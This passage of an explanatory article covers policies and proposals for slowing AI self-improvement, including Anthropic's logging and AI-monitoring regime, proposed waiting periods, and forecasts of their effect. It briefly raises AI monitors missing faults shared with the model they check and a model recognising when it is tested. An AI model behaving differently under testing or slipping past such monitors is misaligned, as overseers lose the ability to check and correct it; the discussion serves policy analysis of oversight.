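The policy lets Anthropic act on either observed or expected progress. Acting on expectations helps because benchmark scores reflect research finished months earlier, so a company that waits for a clear trend in them may adopt safeguards too late. The distinction mattered in the summer, when Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unpublished report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

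Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment, and the filing doesn't specify the models or the expected acceleration, so readers know the company's conclusion but can't judge the reasons for it.

Meeting the threshold calls for what Anthropic's policy names an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. It doesn't require Anthropic to stop training, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold would require OpenAI to stop. These logs and searches would make a self-training loop much easier to investigate. But if a model from the same loop reads the logs, it may miss the faults it shares with the model it is checking.

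The policy separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. One recommendation is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even an employee with the most access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the stricter standard alone, arguing that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI development moves.

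On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nevertheless postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, was not responding to a security incident, and would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

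### Legal duties and proposals

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies followed Anthropic in adopting similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit the code and California's law. It has risk tiers for loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers reporting serious incidents and who is responsible for managing risk. It has no tier for self-improvement, which remains in the company's own *Preparedness Framework*. This suggests OpenAI regards a self-training loop as a legal matter mainly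 when it creates one of the other risks, such as losing control of a model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes that US law go further and require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with about the same access as employees. He also wants a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, by which he means models that build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the proposal would generally let states pass stricter laws, and complying with the federal law wouldn't protect a company from liability.

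Congress has not passed such a law. The closest proposal is a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### Would slowing the loop help?

The most specific estimates of what a delay achieves come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026) reports them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the group's model to estimate how a delay would affect when superintelligence arrives.

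| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
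| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A wait has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If research runs at speed v with the old model and u with the new one, a wait of w days costs

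delay = w × (1 − v/u)

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days and a 60-day wait delays it by 20. Over six generations of models, these delays add up to 28 and 120 days, not far from Gould and Bostock's 37 and 126. The pretraining delay has an even smaller effect because it happens only once and other research continues.

Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain. They also depend on one group's model, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them. The 60- to 90-day estimate rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A law that took 18 months to come into force would start much later.

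Even so, the estimates are a problem for Amodei's proposal. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier argument that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but they estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about four months.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that Anthropic should stop unilaterally. Häggström calculates that even if research stopped completely during each wait, the waits would add only 84 days over six generations. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

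Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing its lead. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than that lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If both are right, the US couldn't gain enough time by slowing down on its own.

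Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build powerful AI safely. He favours letting automation continue in steps, with testing and limits at each. He compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

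Steps can be useful even if they barely change the date of superintelligence. A two-week wait gives evaluators a chance to find a fault before the model influences its successor. The six-week pretraining delay could also be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix weaknesses in its security. Lifland also thinks the 14-day experiment is useful practice for longer waits. Whether these benefits are enough depends mostly on whether people can find the important faults in the time available. The bugs that Anthropic's reviewer would have missed are a reason to doubt that they can, and a model that recognises when it is being tested would be even harder to check in two weeks.

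The two sides agree more about collective limits than about stopping alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei and Pachocki signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei and Lifland still disagree about what a limit should be based on. Amodei would let the government block the training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving it that power, but prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about individual models. A cap could slow the self-improvement loop without anyone having to prove first that a particular model was dangerous.
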